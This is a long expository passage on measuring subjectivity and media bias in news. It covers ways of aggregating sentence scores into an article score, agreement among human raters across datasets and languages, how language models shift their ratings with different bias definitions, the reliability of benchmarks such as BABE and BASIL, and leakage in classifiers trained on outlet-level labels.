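Readers usually want a score for the whole article, but most classifiers rate sentences. The most common way to score the article is to report the share of its sentences that are flagged. Escouflaire and colleagues trace this method to Wiebe, who measured a text's subjectivity as the proportion of its sentences that were subjective. Other options are the mean sentence score and the highest sentence score. With the classifier's probabilities for the museum passage, the share is 0.25, the mean is 0.40 and the maximum is 0.90.

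The example uses two invented articles of ten sentences each. In article A, six sentences have a probability of 0.55 and four have 0.10. In article B, three sentences have 0.90 and seven have 0.20. The last column shows article B after an editor has added ten sentences of plain background at 0.05 each.

| Article score | Article A | Article B | Article B with background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share above 0.5 | 60% | 30% | 15% |
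| Share above 0.6 | 0% | 30% | 15% |
| Mean | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Maximum | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Article A is more opinionated than B when measured by the share of sentences scoring above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, A's share falls to zero and B's stays the same, so A is rated perfectly objective and B more opinionated. B also has the higher mean and maximum scores. After the editor adds the background to B, its mean falls below A's, although B still contains every judgement it did before.

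A long article with plenty of background will therefore tend to look objective when scored by its share of flagged sentences or its mean sentence score. Scoring by the maximum tends to make long articles look biased, because a single wrongly flagged sentence can be enough to mark the whole article. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5 per cent of descriptive sentences and its errors are independent. An article of ten purely descriptive sentences then has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^10), and an article of forty has an 87 per cent chance.

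The same problem occurs when word labels are combined into a sentence label. To compare an older word-level program with their sentence classifiers, Spinde and colleagues counted a sentence as biased if the program flagged any word in it. This takes the maximum over words, which gives long sentences more chances to be counted as biased.

The meaning of an average also depends on what the sentence scores measure, so two systems can both give an article 0.4 and be measuring different things. A classifier's probability is how confident it is that a sentence is judging, so 0.55 means that the sentence is probably judging but could go either way, not that it is mildly judging. If the probabilities are accurate, their mean estimates the share of judging sentences, but not how harsh the judgements are. Savinova and Moscoso del Prado Martín's model was trained on ratings of degree, so the mean of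 its scores describes how subjective the sentences are on average.

In *A Study of Factuality, Objectivity and Relevance* (2016), Lioma, Larsen and colleagues used Wiebe and Riloff's method to label 10,000 training sentences automatically, trained a classifier on them and scored each document by its share of objective sentences. About 8 per cent of a collection of official documents and newspaper stories scored as highly objective, compared with about 94 per cent of some 83,000 web pages, a large part of which were spam. They suspected that the cause was the strings of keywords that spammers add to attract search engines. These strings contain no opinions, so the classifier can label them as objective, which gives the page a higher score than most journalism.

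The maximum sentence score is the natural choice for an editor looking for lapses in straight news, provided that a person reads the flagged sentence before acting on it. The share of flagged sentences is suitable for comparing how much opinion different articles contain, as long as the articles are similar in length and kind and their ranking stays the same when the threshold changes.

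## Studies of human raters: how far people agree on the labels

Trained classifiers learn from human labels, and researchers test prompted language models against such labels. The meaning of either kind of score therefore depends on the instructions the raters received and how much they agreed.

### The rules behind the labels

*A Corpus for Sentence-level Subjectivity Detection on English News Articles* (2023) introduced NewsSD-ENG, a collection of 1,049 sentences from English news articles on controversial topics. Raters labelled 638 sentences objective and 411 subjective. The instructions from NewsSD-ENG now cover news data in nine languages. In *On the Definition of Prescriptive Annotation Guidelines for Language-Agnostic Subjectivity Detection*, Ruggeri, Antici and colleagues (2023) explain that they wanted the rules to help fact-checkers, who can check an objective sentence as it stands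 but have to rewrite a subjective one to extract a checkable claim.

Four kinds of sentence caused trouble in their trial rounds, so each got a rule:

| Kind of sentence | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations | objective | "Crosbie is an extremely violent man who has no place in society" |
| The author's feelings and impressions | objective | "He looked like he was on the verge of crying." |
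| Intensifiers | subjective | rockets "that have so damaged Moscow's logistics" |
| Speculation | subjective | "Putin will hope to sow uncertainty" |

The quotation rule follows from labelling only the author's view. A sentence that merely reports someone else's opinion is objective, however harsh the opinion and whether or not it appears in quotation marks. Riloff and Wiebe's definition has the opposite rule, so classifiers built on the two definitions can give opposite labels to the same quotation. A drawback of counting only the author's view is that every sentence in an article that quotes only one side could be labelled objective.

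The rule on feelings is stranger, because Ruggeri and colleagues label sentences that report a feeling as objective while accepting that they convey a subjective point of view. They do so because a fact-checker can neither verify a feeling nor restate it more objectively. "Objective" here means something close to "leave this sentence alone", which makes sense in a fact-checking pipeline but not in a score for news style, where a reporter could describe personal grief for a whole paragraph without losing points. The rule's limits are also unclear. "I was disgusted by the minister's speech" reports a feeling, but most readers would take it as a verdict on the speech.

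Ruggeri and colleagues tested drafts of the rules on English and Italian news with six raters. In the first round, the average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.39. For the second round, they revised the rules and had half the raters read the sentences in their original order and the other half read them shuffled. Average kappa was 0.53 in the shuffled group and 0.38 in the group with context. The researchers concluded that raters should work without context.

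With only three people in each group, the gap in agreement may partly reflect who was in which group. Even if the gap is real, higher agreement does not make the labels more valid. In "The mayor finally took questions on Tuesday", for example, "finally" is a dig if the previous sentence says the mayor had dodged reporters for a month, but not if it says the mayor was last on the list of speakers. Raters who can't see that sentence have less to disagree about because they lack information that the article's readers have.

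### Agreement across languages

Entrants in CheckThat!'s *Task 1*, part of an annual competition for fact-checking software, must decide whether a sentence expresses its author's subjective view. The organisers use the NewsSD-ENG guidelines for every language. Ruggeri, Muti and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Subjectivity*, give these agreement figures for the 2025 data:

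| Language | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| German | three | kappa 0.55 |
| Arabic | online workers | kappa 0.54 |
| Italian | same method as English | alpha 0.53 |
| English | seven, three per sentence | alpha 0.43 |
| Greek | six | alpha 0.36 |
| Romanian | two | kappa 0.30 |
| Polish | one | none |
| Ukrainian | one | none |

The English alpha of 0.43 suggests that raters split on more sentences than ended up labelled subjective. About 28 per cent of the English test sentences got the subjective label. If individual raters used that label about as often, two labels drawn at random would differ 41 per cent of the time. An alpha of 0.43 means that pairs of raters disagreed 57 per cent as often as that, or about 23 per cent of the time. Each sentence had three raters, and in a split vote two of the three pairs disagree, so the raters were split on about 35 per cent of the sentences.

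Agreement also depends on which sentences the raters get. The three German raters had a kappa of 0.70 on the previous year's test set but 0.55 on this one. The drop surprised them, so they discussed every disputed sentence until they reached a consensus. Nobody can calculate agreement for Polish and Ukrainian, where a classifier's score shows only how well it matches one person's labels.

The overview prints one subjective and one objective sentence for each of the nine languages, so readers can check them against the quotation rule. Most of the relevant examples follow it. The objective Ukrainian example quotes Donald Trump on immigration, and the objective Greek one attributes a health warning to an organisation. The objective Bulgarian example, in which the writer admits feeling stupid on learning the facts, follows the rule on feelings. But the subjective Ukrainian example only reports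 a vice-chancellor's belief that European regulation is not coping with a task, so under the quotation rule it should be objective. The subjective German example is borderline. In it, the Greens point out that they would like to be more generous but "unfortunately" cannot get their way, and the regret could be the party's or the writer's.

One clear error among 18 sentences is weak evidence of the error rate in about 14,000. But the 18 were chosen to illustrate the labels, and the error is in a language with only one rater, so there was no second rater to catch it.

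The Arabic data have a more serious problem. In *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues (2025) report that their prompted language models came first in the competition for Arabic. Yet in their preparatory tests, macro-F1 on Arabic stayed below 0.55 whatever prompt they used, while a similar method reached 0.84 on the 2023 Arabic data. Translating the sentences into English barely helped, so the language itself was probably not the cause of the low scores.

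When they read the sentences, they found labels that contradicted the guidelines. A call for other fronts to unite with the people of Jenin against "the enemy" was labelled objective, although the Arabic criteria treat politically charged language as subjective. An announcement of a live World Cup broadcast and a report of Iranian Covid-19 figures were both labelled subjective. One of the team, a native Arabic speaker, relabelled some of the data, and the macro-F1 rose to 0.65. That supports their suspicion, though the relabeller had helped to build the system. Bad labels probably explain only part of the gap, since 0.65 is still far from 0.84.

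Some of these labels may reflect the raters' backgrounds rather than mistakes. The Arabic sentences come largely from a collection called ThatiAR. Suwaileh, Hasanain and colleagues (2025), in *ThatiAR*, found that its raters' political, cultural and religious backgrounds strongly influenced their labels, especially at the start of the work. A rater for whom "the enemy" is the usual name may sincerely see no judgement in it. In Westerståhl's Vietnam study, Swedish newsrooms also failed to see the judgement in "the enemy".

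### Trained raters and online workers

Raters in early studies agreed even less about bias than about subjectivity. Spinde and colleagues list two earlier collections labelled by online workers. In one, with 2,057 sentences about a single event, alpha was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. In the other, with 966 sentences, average kappa was about zero, so a classifier trained on either set would have almost no consistent pattern to learn.

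Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021), in *MBIC*, tried to get higher agreement by giving more careful instructions. They recruited 784 online workers in the United States and showed each of 1,700 sentences to ten of them. Workers who failed a question about the instructions had to reread them before going on. Workers earned a small bonus for each word they marked as slanted that somebody else had also marked, and paid a small penalty for each word nobody else had marked. This rewards people for guessing what others will say, which could raise agreement without improving anyone's judgement. Even so, kappa for whole sentences was only 0.21.

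BABE, the collection of expert labels described earlier, began with the same 1,700 sentences. This time the raters were master's students with top grades. In their first three weeks they met weekly to discuss their labels, which they had to hand in beforehand so that they couldn't copy each other. They also had to give reasons. The team dropped one rater's work on that basis and rewrote the instructions several times as problems came up. Eight students rated each of the original sentences, with these results:

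| On the same 1,700 sentences | Online workers | Trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha for "biased" or "not biased" | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Alpha for "opinion", "fact" or "mixed" | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Sentences with a majority for "biased" | 60% | 44% |
| Sentences with no majority | 9% | 9% |
| Words counted as biased | 3,283 | 1,530 |

Five of the students then rated another 2,000 sentences, bringing the total to 3,700. Alpha for bias across the full set was 0.40. About half the sentences are labelled "biased", so by the same arithmetic as before, two trained raters still disagree on roughly three sentences in ten.

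Training clearly helped, but the comparison does not show which group was right. At least 272 sentences that a majority of online workers called biased lost that label when students rated them. Spinde and colleagues believe the students were better at telling bias from merely heated language, which is plausible because the students had to give reasons every week. But a small group that meets every week will also develop shared habits, which may explain some of the gain in agreement. If the aim is to predict what ordinary readers find slanted, the online workers are arguably the better sample.

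### One kind of bias, three definitions

All these studies gave every rater the same definition, but Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) varied it in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*. They registered their plan and hypotheses in advance and recruited 354 people in the United States to rate 300 English-language news articles from 39 outlets.

They chose four kinds of bias: linguistic, gender, political and context bias, the last of which covers omitted facts and one-sided sourcing. For each kind they took three definitions from the research literature and wrote a short and a long version of each, making 24 texts. For linguistic bias the definitions were:

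- **Word choice.** Loaded words push the reader towards liking or disliking someone, as when police have "crushed a mob" and not "dispersed the crowd".
- **Grammar.** The sentence structure hides or highlights who is responsible, as when benefits "were cut" and no minister appears.
- **Demeaning labels.** The article calls people names, such as "junkies" for people with an addiction.

Each participant saw one randomly assigned definition of each kind of bias and did not know that others existed. Participants read six articles and rated how far they agreed that each article contained each kind of bias, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), giving 8,496 ratings in total. Because the assignment was random, a consistent difference between the groups must come from the definitions.

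The average rating for linguistic bias was 3.77 under the word-choice definition, 3.40 under the grammar definition and 2.97 under the definition about labels. The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so the same articles fall on the biased side under the first definition and on the unbiased side under the other two. The gaps were smaller for gender bias, where averages ran from 2.02 to 2.33, and smaller again for political and context bias, at about 0.2 points. Longer definitions raised the linguistic ratings from 3.24 to 3.50 and had no detectable effect on ratings for the other three types of bias.

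Some of this is appropriate, since an article with loaded verbs but no insults should score high under the first definition and low under the third. But all three are called "linguistic bias", so two research teams can publish collections under that name that measure different things.

The choice among the three definitions accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in individual linguistic ratings and about 1 per cent or less in the other kinds of rating. Most of the variation came from the articles and the people reading them. Wessel and colleagues call the choice of definition a primary driver of disagreement, which holds for average ratings but is too strong for individual ones.

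Differences between people remained large even among those who used the same definition. Wessel and colleagues measured this on the 15 per cent of article and definition combinations that two to four people had rated:

| Kind of bias | Alpha within one definition | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.56 | 0.47 to 0.63 |
| Context | 0.18 | 0.07 to 0.28 |
| Linguistic | 0.17 | 0.06 to 0.27 |
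| Gender | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.24 |

Political bias stands out because participants agreed on it fairly well and a different definition hardly changed their ratings. This suggests that American readers share a working idea of what it is. They don't seem to share one of linguistic bias, the kind that most wording scores are meant to measure. Clearer definitions would probably not fix this, since participants found all 24 about equally clear.

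Confident participants gave more extreme ratings but did not agree with each other more. Giving their answers extra weight would therefore make the average harsher or milder without making it more reliable.

### The same definitions given to language models

Wessel and colleagues gave the same articles and the same three definitions to four language models, and each model rated every article under every definition, for 28,800 ratings in total. The models were GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and two small models that anyone can download, Llama 3.1 8B from Meta and Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba. The exact figures may not carry over to the newer, stronger models that now exist. The table shows the largest gap between the average ratings under any two of the definitions.

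| Who rated | Linguistic bias | Gender bias | Political bias | Context bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1.47 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

(The human averages given above imply a gap of 0.80 for linguistic bias, slightly less than the paper's comparison figure of 0.84.)

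The models' ratings shifted more than people's in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 1.3 to 4 times as much. The exception was Llama on gender bias, which gave almost every article the lowest rating, so its ratings had no room to shift. Wessel and colleagues suggest that people's general idea of bias influences how they apply any definition they are given, while models apply the definition more literally.

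If that is right, the larger shifts are partly useful. A researcher who wants to count only demeaning labels needs a rater that ignores everything else, and a model may do this better than a person. But the shifts are a weakness in a published score called simply "bias", because whoever writes the prompt can move the result by more than a point on a six-point scale. The models' stated confidence hardly varied, so it did not signal the problem.

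The models also rated articles as less biased than people did, with averages from 2.09 to 2.45, compared with 3.11 for people. GPT-4o's ratings correlated closely with Claude's, at 0.73 to 0.82, but the models' correlations with people were only 0.26 to 0.51. Noise in the human ratings explains part of these lower correlations, since each article had only about seven human ratings for each kind of bias. The comparison still shows that agreement between two models is poor evidence that either matches human judgement.

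### Raters' politics

Psychologists have long known that people tend to see coverage as biased against their own side. *An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias* (Spinde, 2021) cites this "hostile media effect" as one reason raters disagree, along with age, education and knowledge of the topic.

Some labelled collections show traces of the raters' own politics. In MBIC, Spinde and colleagues found that raters with similar politics agreed more, especially liberals, who were also the largest group. The trained raters for BASIL, a collection of news articles grouped by event, did not know which outlet had published each article. Even so, according to *In Plain Sight* (2019), they sometimes marked a policy they disliked as negative bias. For instance, a liberal rater might take the mere mention of a politician's support for an anti-abortion law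 as an attack on that politician.

The 2026 experiment seems to contradict this. After accounting for the definitions, Wessel and colleagues found that any effect of political orientation on ratings was within 0.10 points in either direction for all four kinds of bias. They had set that limit in advance as the smallest effect that would matter.

The two findings are compatible, because two groups can give the same average rating and still disagree about particular articles. Suppose a liberal rates a left-wing article 2 and a right-wing one 4, and a conservative does the reverse. Both average 3, so politics has no effect on the average rating, yet they disagree by two points on each article. Wessel and colleagues deliberately mixed articles from left, centre and right, so opposite reactions could cancel out in this way. Their result is good evidence that liberals and conservatives don't differ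 much in how readily they call articles biased, but weak evidence that they agree on which articles are biased.

The limit of 0.10 may also be less strict than it looks. If it applies to each step on the study's eight-point political scale, as a regression coefficient normally would, people at opposite ends could differ by up to 0.7 points and still be within the limit.

The political makeup of the rating group matters most when the articles lean one way. If mostly liberal raters judge mostly conservative articles, there are few opposite reactions to offset theirs.

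### Noise or a real difference in judgement

Researchers disagree about what to do with all this disagreement. One view treats it as noise around a right answer, caused by haste, misread instructions and tired raters. Averaging is then the remedy, and a standard formula gives the number of raters needed. If r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

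If we take the alphas from the 2026 experiment as r, an average rating of political bias needs about four raters to reach a reliability of 0.80. An average rating of linguistic bias needs about 20, but the confidence interval is wide, and the true number could be anywhere from 11 to over 60. BABE's five raters per sentence would be far too few if they agreed as little as the raters of linguistic bias did. They agreed more, with an alpha of 0.40, which gives their average rating a reliability of about 0.77.

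The other view is that raters disagree because they judge differently, and that no single rating is correct. Averaging then produces a precise score that hides the disagreement. If five people rate an article 2 and five rate it 5, the average is 3.5. An article that five people rate 3 and five rate 4 gets the same average. Adding more raters from the same population makes the average more stable but doesn't remove the split.

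Asking raters to label the same article twice would help to distinguish noise, where a rater changes their answer, from a difference of opinion, where a rater repeats an answer that others reject. Participants in the 2026 experiment rated each article only once, and Wessel and colleagues recommend including hidden duplicates in future studies.

Until somebody does this at scale, the best guide is the kind of sentence in dispute. The disputed labels for the World Cup announcement and the vice-chancellor's belief are mistakes that a second reader can correct, because the guidelines have a rule that covers them. Ruggeri and colleagues treat disagreement in general as a sign that the rules need more work. That approach works well for quotations but less well for "so damaged", which they found hard to classify as the author's opinion or a description. They settled the matter by making intensifiers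 a sign of subjectivity. Raters who follow that rule will agree more, but only because they no longer have to judge such phrases for themselves.

A single score is therefore reasonable for political bias, or for subjectivity under detailed rules, if it is published with the rules and a margin of error. For slanted wording in general, the share of raters who objected is more informative than a majority label, which treats a three-to-two split the same as a unanimous vote. A classifier can learn to predict that share. Wessel and colleagues also advise anyone who labels text with a language model to use at least two definitions and publish the difference between the results. They found the largest differences for articles near the middle of the scale, where a small shift is enough to change the label from "neutral" to "biased".

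## Benchmark tests: accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar text

A benchmark is a shared collection of labelled text that researchers use to compare their programs. They train a program on one part and test it on the rest, so the test sentences are new to the program but usually have the same topics, outlets and raters as the training sentences. A harder test takes its sentences from another collection or another language. Scoring real news is closer to the harder test, because new articles cover events that are not in any training set.

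### Subjectivity in eight languages

More than 20 teams entered the 2025 CheckThat! competition on subjectivity. The organisers provided no training sentences in Greek, Polish, Romanian or Ukrainian, so programs had to apply what they had learned from other languages. Ruggeri and colleagues report these results, along with the scores of a simple baseline program that the organisers built:

| Language | Own training data | Test sentences | Best macro-F1 | Baseline |
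|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | yes | 347 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Romanian | no | 206 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Italian | yes | 299 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| English | yes | 300 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Polish | no | 315 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Arabic | yes | 1,036 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Ukrainian | no | 297 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Greek | no | 284 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

(The abstract of their overview swaps the Greek and Ukrainian figures.)

The top four languages are too close to rank. A program that labels 80 per cent of 300 sentences correctly has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. In English, first and second place were 0.01 apart, or roughly three sentences.

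The Greek score is even weaker than it looks, because a program that always answers "objective" would get a macro-F1 of 0.45 on the Greek test set, where only 48 of the 284 sentences are subjective. Five of the 13 teams clearly beat that score, and the organisers' baseline scored below it.

The Romanian score suggests that programs can do well in a new language, but the Romanian test sentences come from only four articles, and a different four might have given a very different result. The team that won in Romanian also won in English, yet it scored 0.52 in Polish and 0.41 in Greek. The runner-up in English came last in all four languages without training data. A high score in English is therefore a poor predictor of how the same program will do in other languages. Low agreement among raters doesn't explain the gap between Romanian and Greek, since agreement was even lower for Romanian.

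Prompted language models, which were older than those now available, had equally uneven results. The team that used them to win in Arabic also won in Polish but finished below the baseline in Ukrainian.

### One benchmark, many scores

BABE, the collection of expert-labelled sentences from American news, is a common benchmark for slanted wording. Fahs and colleagues list published macro-F1 scores on it from 0.80 to 0.93. A model first trained on headlines with outlet-level labels scored lowest, and bias-detector, by Ghosh and colleagues, scored highest.

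Scores for a single model vary almost as much as this gap when different people test it. The table compares the original scores with retests from *MAGPIE* (Horych, Wessel and colleagues, 2024), *HierBias* (2026) and *LLM BiasScope* (2026). DA-RoBERTa is the model trained first on Wikipedia's neutrality edits and then on BABE.

| Model | First published score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| DA-RoBERTa | 0.81 | 0.84 (Ghosh and colleagues), 0.82 (*LLM BiasScope*), 0.78 (*MAGPIE*) |
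| bias-detector | 0.93 | 0.86 (*LLM BiasScope*), 0.83 (*HierBias*) |

Bias-detector is an ordinary RoBERTa model trained directly on BABE. Others who trained such a model reported scores of 0.85 (Fahs and colleagues), 0.81 (*MAGPIE*) and 0.76 (*HierBias*). Scores for the same basic approach therefore range from 0.76 to 0.93.

Chance explains only a little of this. On a test set of 740 sentences, a fifth of BABE, the margin of error is about 2.6 points either way. Differences in procedure probably explain more:

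- Fahs and colleagues tested on one fixed fifth of the sentences. Ghosh and colleagues divided BABE into five parts, tested on each part in turn after training on the other four, and averaged the results. *MAGPIE* reports the average of 30 runs with different random starting points.
- Ghosh and colleagues tuned the training settings carefully, while Fahs and colleagues did not tune them at all.
- The F1 in *LLM BiasScope* combines precision and recall for one category only, so it is not a macro-F1.
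- Anybody who downloads a finished model and tests it on BABE may be testing it on sentences from its own training data.

Even the ranking of the models changes from paper to paper. DA-RoBERTa scored three points below plain RoBERTa in *MAGPIE* and five points above it in *HierBias*. Small differences between papers therefore mean very little, and a comparison is much more reliable when one team runs all the models under the same conditions.

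*MAGPIE* compares RoBERTa's performance with and without training on related tasks. Horych and colleagues trained the model on 59 tasks, ranging from recognising emotions to spotting fake news, with 1.2 million sentences in all, before training it on BABE. It scored 0.84 on average, against 0.81 without the extra tasks. With ten tasks picked at random, it scored 0.82, so wider training seems to help, though only by a few points.

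The gain was smaller still on a broader benchmark. *Introducing MBIB* (Wessel, Horych and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 115 datasets and combined 22 into a test of eight kinds of bias. None of the five models tested was best on every kind. The top F1 scores, calculated on all the sentences for each kind of bias, ran from 0.68 for fake news to 0.89 for hate speech. *MAGPIE* later averaged 0.77 across the eight kinds, which its developers call only a marginal improvement.

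Pooling datasets can also hide failures. For what MBIB calls cognitive bias, the best model scored 0.70 on the pooled sentences, but its average score across the two separate datasets was only 0.50. One dataset supplies more than 99 per cent of the sentences, so the pooled score is practically a score for that dataset alone.

### Language models as raters and as teachers

Recent language models can match the trained classifiers on BABE without any training for the task. *MABPD* (Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026) gives three prompted models different roles and has them debate the cases on which they disagree. It disregards any argument that a text is biased unless the model supports it with evidence from the text. The system scored 0.834, against 0.841 for *MAGPIE*, a far smaller gap than differences in test procedure produce. This result calls for some caution because BABE has been public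 for years, so the underlying language model's training data may include some of its sentences with their labels.

Fahs and colleagues tested four models with an older zero-shot method, in which a model judges whether "This example is biased" follows from a sentence. On BABE, three of the models scored at chance level (0.49 or 0.50), and the fourth, a large RoBERTa, scored 0.63. One of the three, DeBERTa-v3, normally beats that RoBERTa at judging what follows from a sentence, so skill at inference evidently did not help. Fahs and colleagues did not test any prompted models, so their results do not conflict with those of *MABPD*.

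Language models can also label data for training a smaller classifier. Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, had language models label more than 48,000 sentences and trained a classifier on them. On BABE and BASIL, it did about as well as or better than a classifier trained on human labels. It also outperformed every model that had supplied its labels, by 5 to 9 per cent on a correlation measure where 1 is a perfect match with the human labels and 0 is no better than chance.

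A classifier can outperform the language models that labelled its training data because their scattered mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of sentences, but it also learns their consistent mistakes. If the language models rarely flag a certain kind of slur, the classifier will probably miss it too. Horych and colleagues also ran stress tests on the classifier, which probe particular behaviours instead of overall accuracy, and found limitations and trade-offs that the benchmark scores did not show.

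Labels made by language models may work best as a supplement to human labels. The *HierBias* model scored 0.836 on BABE when it trained on BABE alone and 0.853 when it also trained on the model-labelled sentences. For a project that can't afford the €10,000 that BABE cost, model-made labels are a sensible way to get enough training data, but the project would still need to pay people to label the test set, because a test set labelled by language models would measure agreement with those models.

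### From BABE to BASIL

Fahs and colleagues also ran their BABE-trained models on BASIL, a collection of articles grouped by event, without any further training:

| Model trained on BABE | Macro-F1 on BABE | Macro-F1 on BASIL |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| DistilBERT | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

Each model lost between 15 and 21 points. The drop may be due to unfamiliar material, since BASIL covers different events and articles, but it may also be due to BASIL's different definition of bias. BASIL's raters marked informational bias as well as slanted wording, while BABE focuses on wording. A plainly worded sentence about the mayor's missed meetings could therefore be labeled biased in BASIL and neutral in BABE.

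Sentence counts from Chen, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Media Bias in News Articles using Gaussian Bias Distributions*, make it possible to estimate how much the definition matters. By their count, BASIL has 7,977 sentences. Of these, 426 have lexical bias, 1,199 have informational bias and 6,352 have neither. Now imagine a perfect detector of slanted wording, which flags exactly the 426 sentences and nothing else. It misses the other 1,199, so its F1 is 0.42 for biased sentences and 0.91 for neutral ones:

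macro-F1 = (0.42 + 0.91) / 2 = 0.66

RoBERTa's 0.70 is slightly higher than that, presumably because it also flagged some of the sentences with informational bias. The change of definition could therefore account for the whole fall. The new topics may still have caused difficulty, because RoBERTa is not a perfect detector and may also have made many mistakes on unfamiliar events.

The share of biased sentences also affects scores. About half of BABE's sentences are biased, compared with a fifth of BASIL's. A classifier that correctly labels 85 per cent of biased sentences and 85 per cent of neutral ones has a macro-F1 of 0.85 when the two kinds are equally common. When only one sentence in five is biased, its macro-F1 is 0.80, because a larger share of the sentences it flags are neutral.

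Fahs and colleagues say they cannot separate the causes. They suggest testing on BASIL's lexical bias alone to remove the difference in definition. The size of the fall is also uncertain because they ran each model only once. In the *HierBias* tests, plain RoBERTa fell by just 7 points, from 0.76 to 0.69, and bias-detector by 9, from 0.83 to 0.74.

The models ranked in almost the same order on both collections, with RoBERTa first and DeBERTa-v3 last. BABE may therefore still help people choose between models, but its scores do not predict the chosen model's accuracy under another definition of bias. Human ratings also changed with the definition in the experiment by Wessel and colleagues.

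### From sentences to whole articles

In 2020, before today's language models, Chen and colleagues tried to classify BASIL's 300 articles as biased or neutral. They used 180 for training, 60 for tuning and 60 for the final test.

BASIL has three reports on each event. When Chen and colleagues kept all three in the same part of the data, so that the test covered only new events, standard classifiers labelled 52 or 53 per cent of the articles correctly. Labelling every article biased would have given 52 per cent. When reports on one event could appear in both the training and test data, the best classifier beat the label-everything-biased strategy by 10 percentage points. It had apparently learned some patterns specific to particular events, which would not help it classify reports on new ones.

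Chen and colleagues then had a BERT model flag biased sentences and predicted each article's label from the number of flags. The predictions were correct for 40 of the 60 articles on new events (67 per cent). This accuracy is probably somewhat overstated, because it is the best result from 30 combinations they tried on the same 60 articles. The margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way.

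Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the human raters' sentence labels in place of BERT's, and the best result was again 67 per cent. This result is more relevant to current systems because it doesn't depend on how good BERT was. Even a program that labelled every sentence exactly as the raters did would have misjudged about a third of the articles with these methods. The raters who judged whole articles evidently responded to more than the number of biased sentences. The position of those sentences predicted the article labels less well than their number did.

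An article score based on the share of flagged sentences can therefore be much less accurate than the sentence classifier it uses. The other results from 2020 are out of date because BERT could process only the first and last 256 words of an article, whereas current language models can process all of it and score it as a whole.

### Quality or house style

Experts have rated the news quality of hundreds of websites but very few individual articles. Researchers who want a large training set therefore often give each article its site's rating. In 20 of the 115 datasets reviewed for MBIB, the labels are based on the outlet.

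McElroy, de Oliveira and Brogly (2025), in *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024*, labelled a very large set of articles by the ratings of the sites that published them. Each site had a score between 0 and 1 that combined several sets of expert ratings. They labelled articles from sites above the median score of 0.83 "high quality" and the rest "low quality". McCutcheon, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Binary classification for perceived quality of headlines and links on worldwide news*, used the same method for headlines and link texts.

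| | Articles | Headlines and links |
|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 1,412,272 | 57,544,214 |
| Number of websites | 579 | 614 |
| Best model | ModernBERT-large | DistilBERT |
| Accuracy | 87.4% | 90.3% |

These figures are high, since guessing would be right half the time, but both teams split the texts at random, so articles from the same site appear in both the training and the test data. Sites in the first study have about 2,400 articles each on average, and a model is trained on roughly 1,950 of them, with their labels, before the test. It can then score well by recognising each site's house style, without learning anything about quality.

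The headline classifier was more accurate than the full-article classifier, even though a headline contains far less evidence of careful reporting. This fits the explanation above, since short texts with a fixed format may well be easy to trace to a site, but it is only weak evidence because the two datasets differ.

Groups of decision trees, which classify a text through a series of yes-or-no questions, did better on the headlines when they were allowed more questions. They got 60 per cent right with up to eight questions in a row, 74 per cent with up to 15, and 87 per cent with up to 30. McCutcheon and colleagues conclude that the patterns of news quality are complex, but a program that was learning to tell hundreds of sites apart would also need many questions.

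They also repeated one test on five random divisions of the data and got almost identical results, which they take as a sign that the model will work beyond their test conditions. But because the divisions were random, every test set contained sites that were also in the training data. The results would be just as stable if the model had only learned to recognise those sites.

Both teams acknowledge that articles from one site can vary in quality. McElroy and colleagues even write that their approach captures "the writing patterns characteristic of news websites". Some of these patterns, such as naming sources or giving exact figures, may be real signs of quality, so the classifiers may have learned something useful along with the house style.

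A fairer test would keep whole sites out of the training data, as Chen and colleagues did with events. For example, a model could train on 463 of the 579 sites and then rate articles from the other 116. The classifier would be useful only for sites that experts have not rated, because anyone can look up the label of a rated site by its address. A random split does not measure how well the classifier rates articles from unrated sites.

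## Controlled tests of what the classifiers respond to

A benchmark score measures how often a program is right, but not which features of the text led to its answers. To find out, researchers change one feature, such as a name or a pair of quotation marks, and check whether the program's rating of the text changes. For instance, swapping "he" for "she" in a neutral sentence should not change its bias rating.

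### Stress tests on one classifier

In *Beyond the Surface*, Wessel and Horych (2024) ran four tests of this kind on a RoBERTa model trained on BABE. The work is early and covers only one model, but it exposed a fault that matters greatly for news.

**Single words.** Wessel and Horych made 100 altered copies of each biased sentence, deleting or swapping words at random, and estimated each word's influence from the changes in the output. Most words had little influence. The most influential ones, such as "Bizarrely", "Lefty" and "heartlessness", each occurred only once in the collection, which suggested to them that the model relies too much on rare, charged words. Part of this pattern is probably statistical, because a word's score was an average over sentences, and an average based on one sentence is more likely to be extreme. A detector of slanted wording should also respond to charged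 words.

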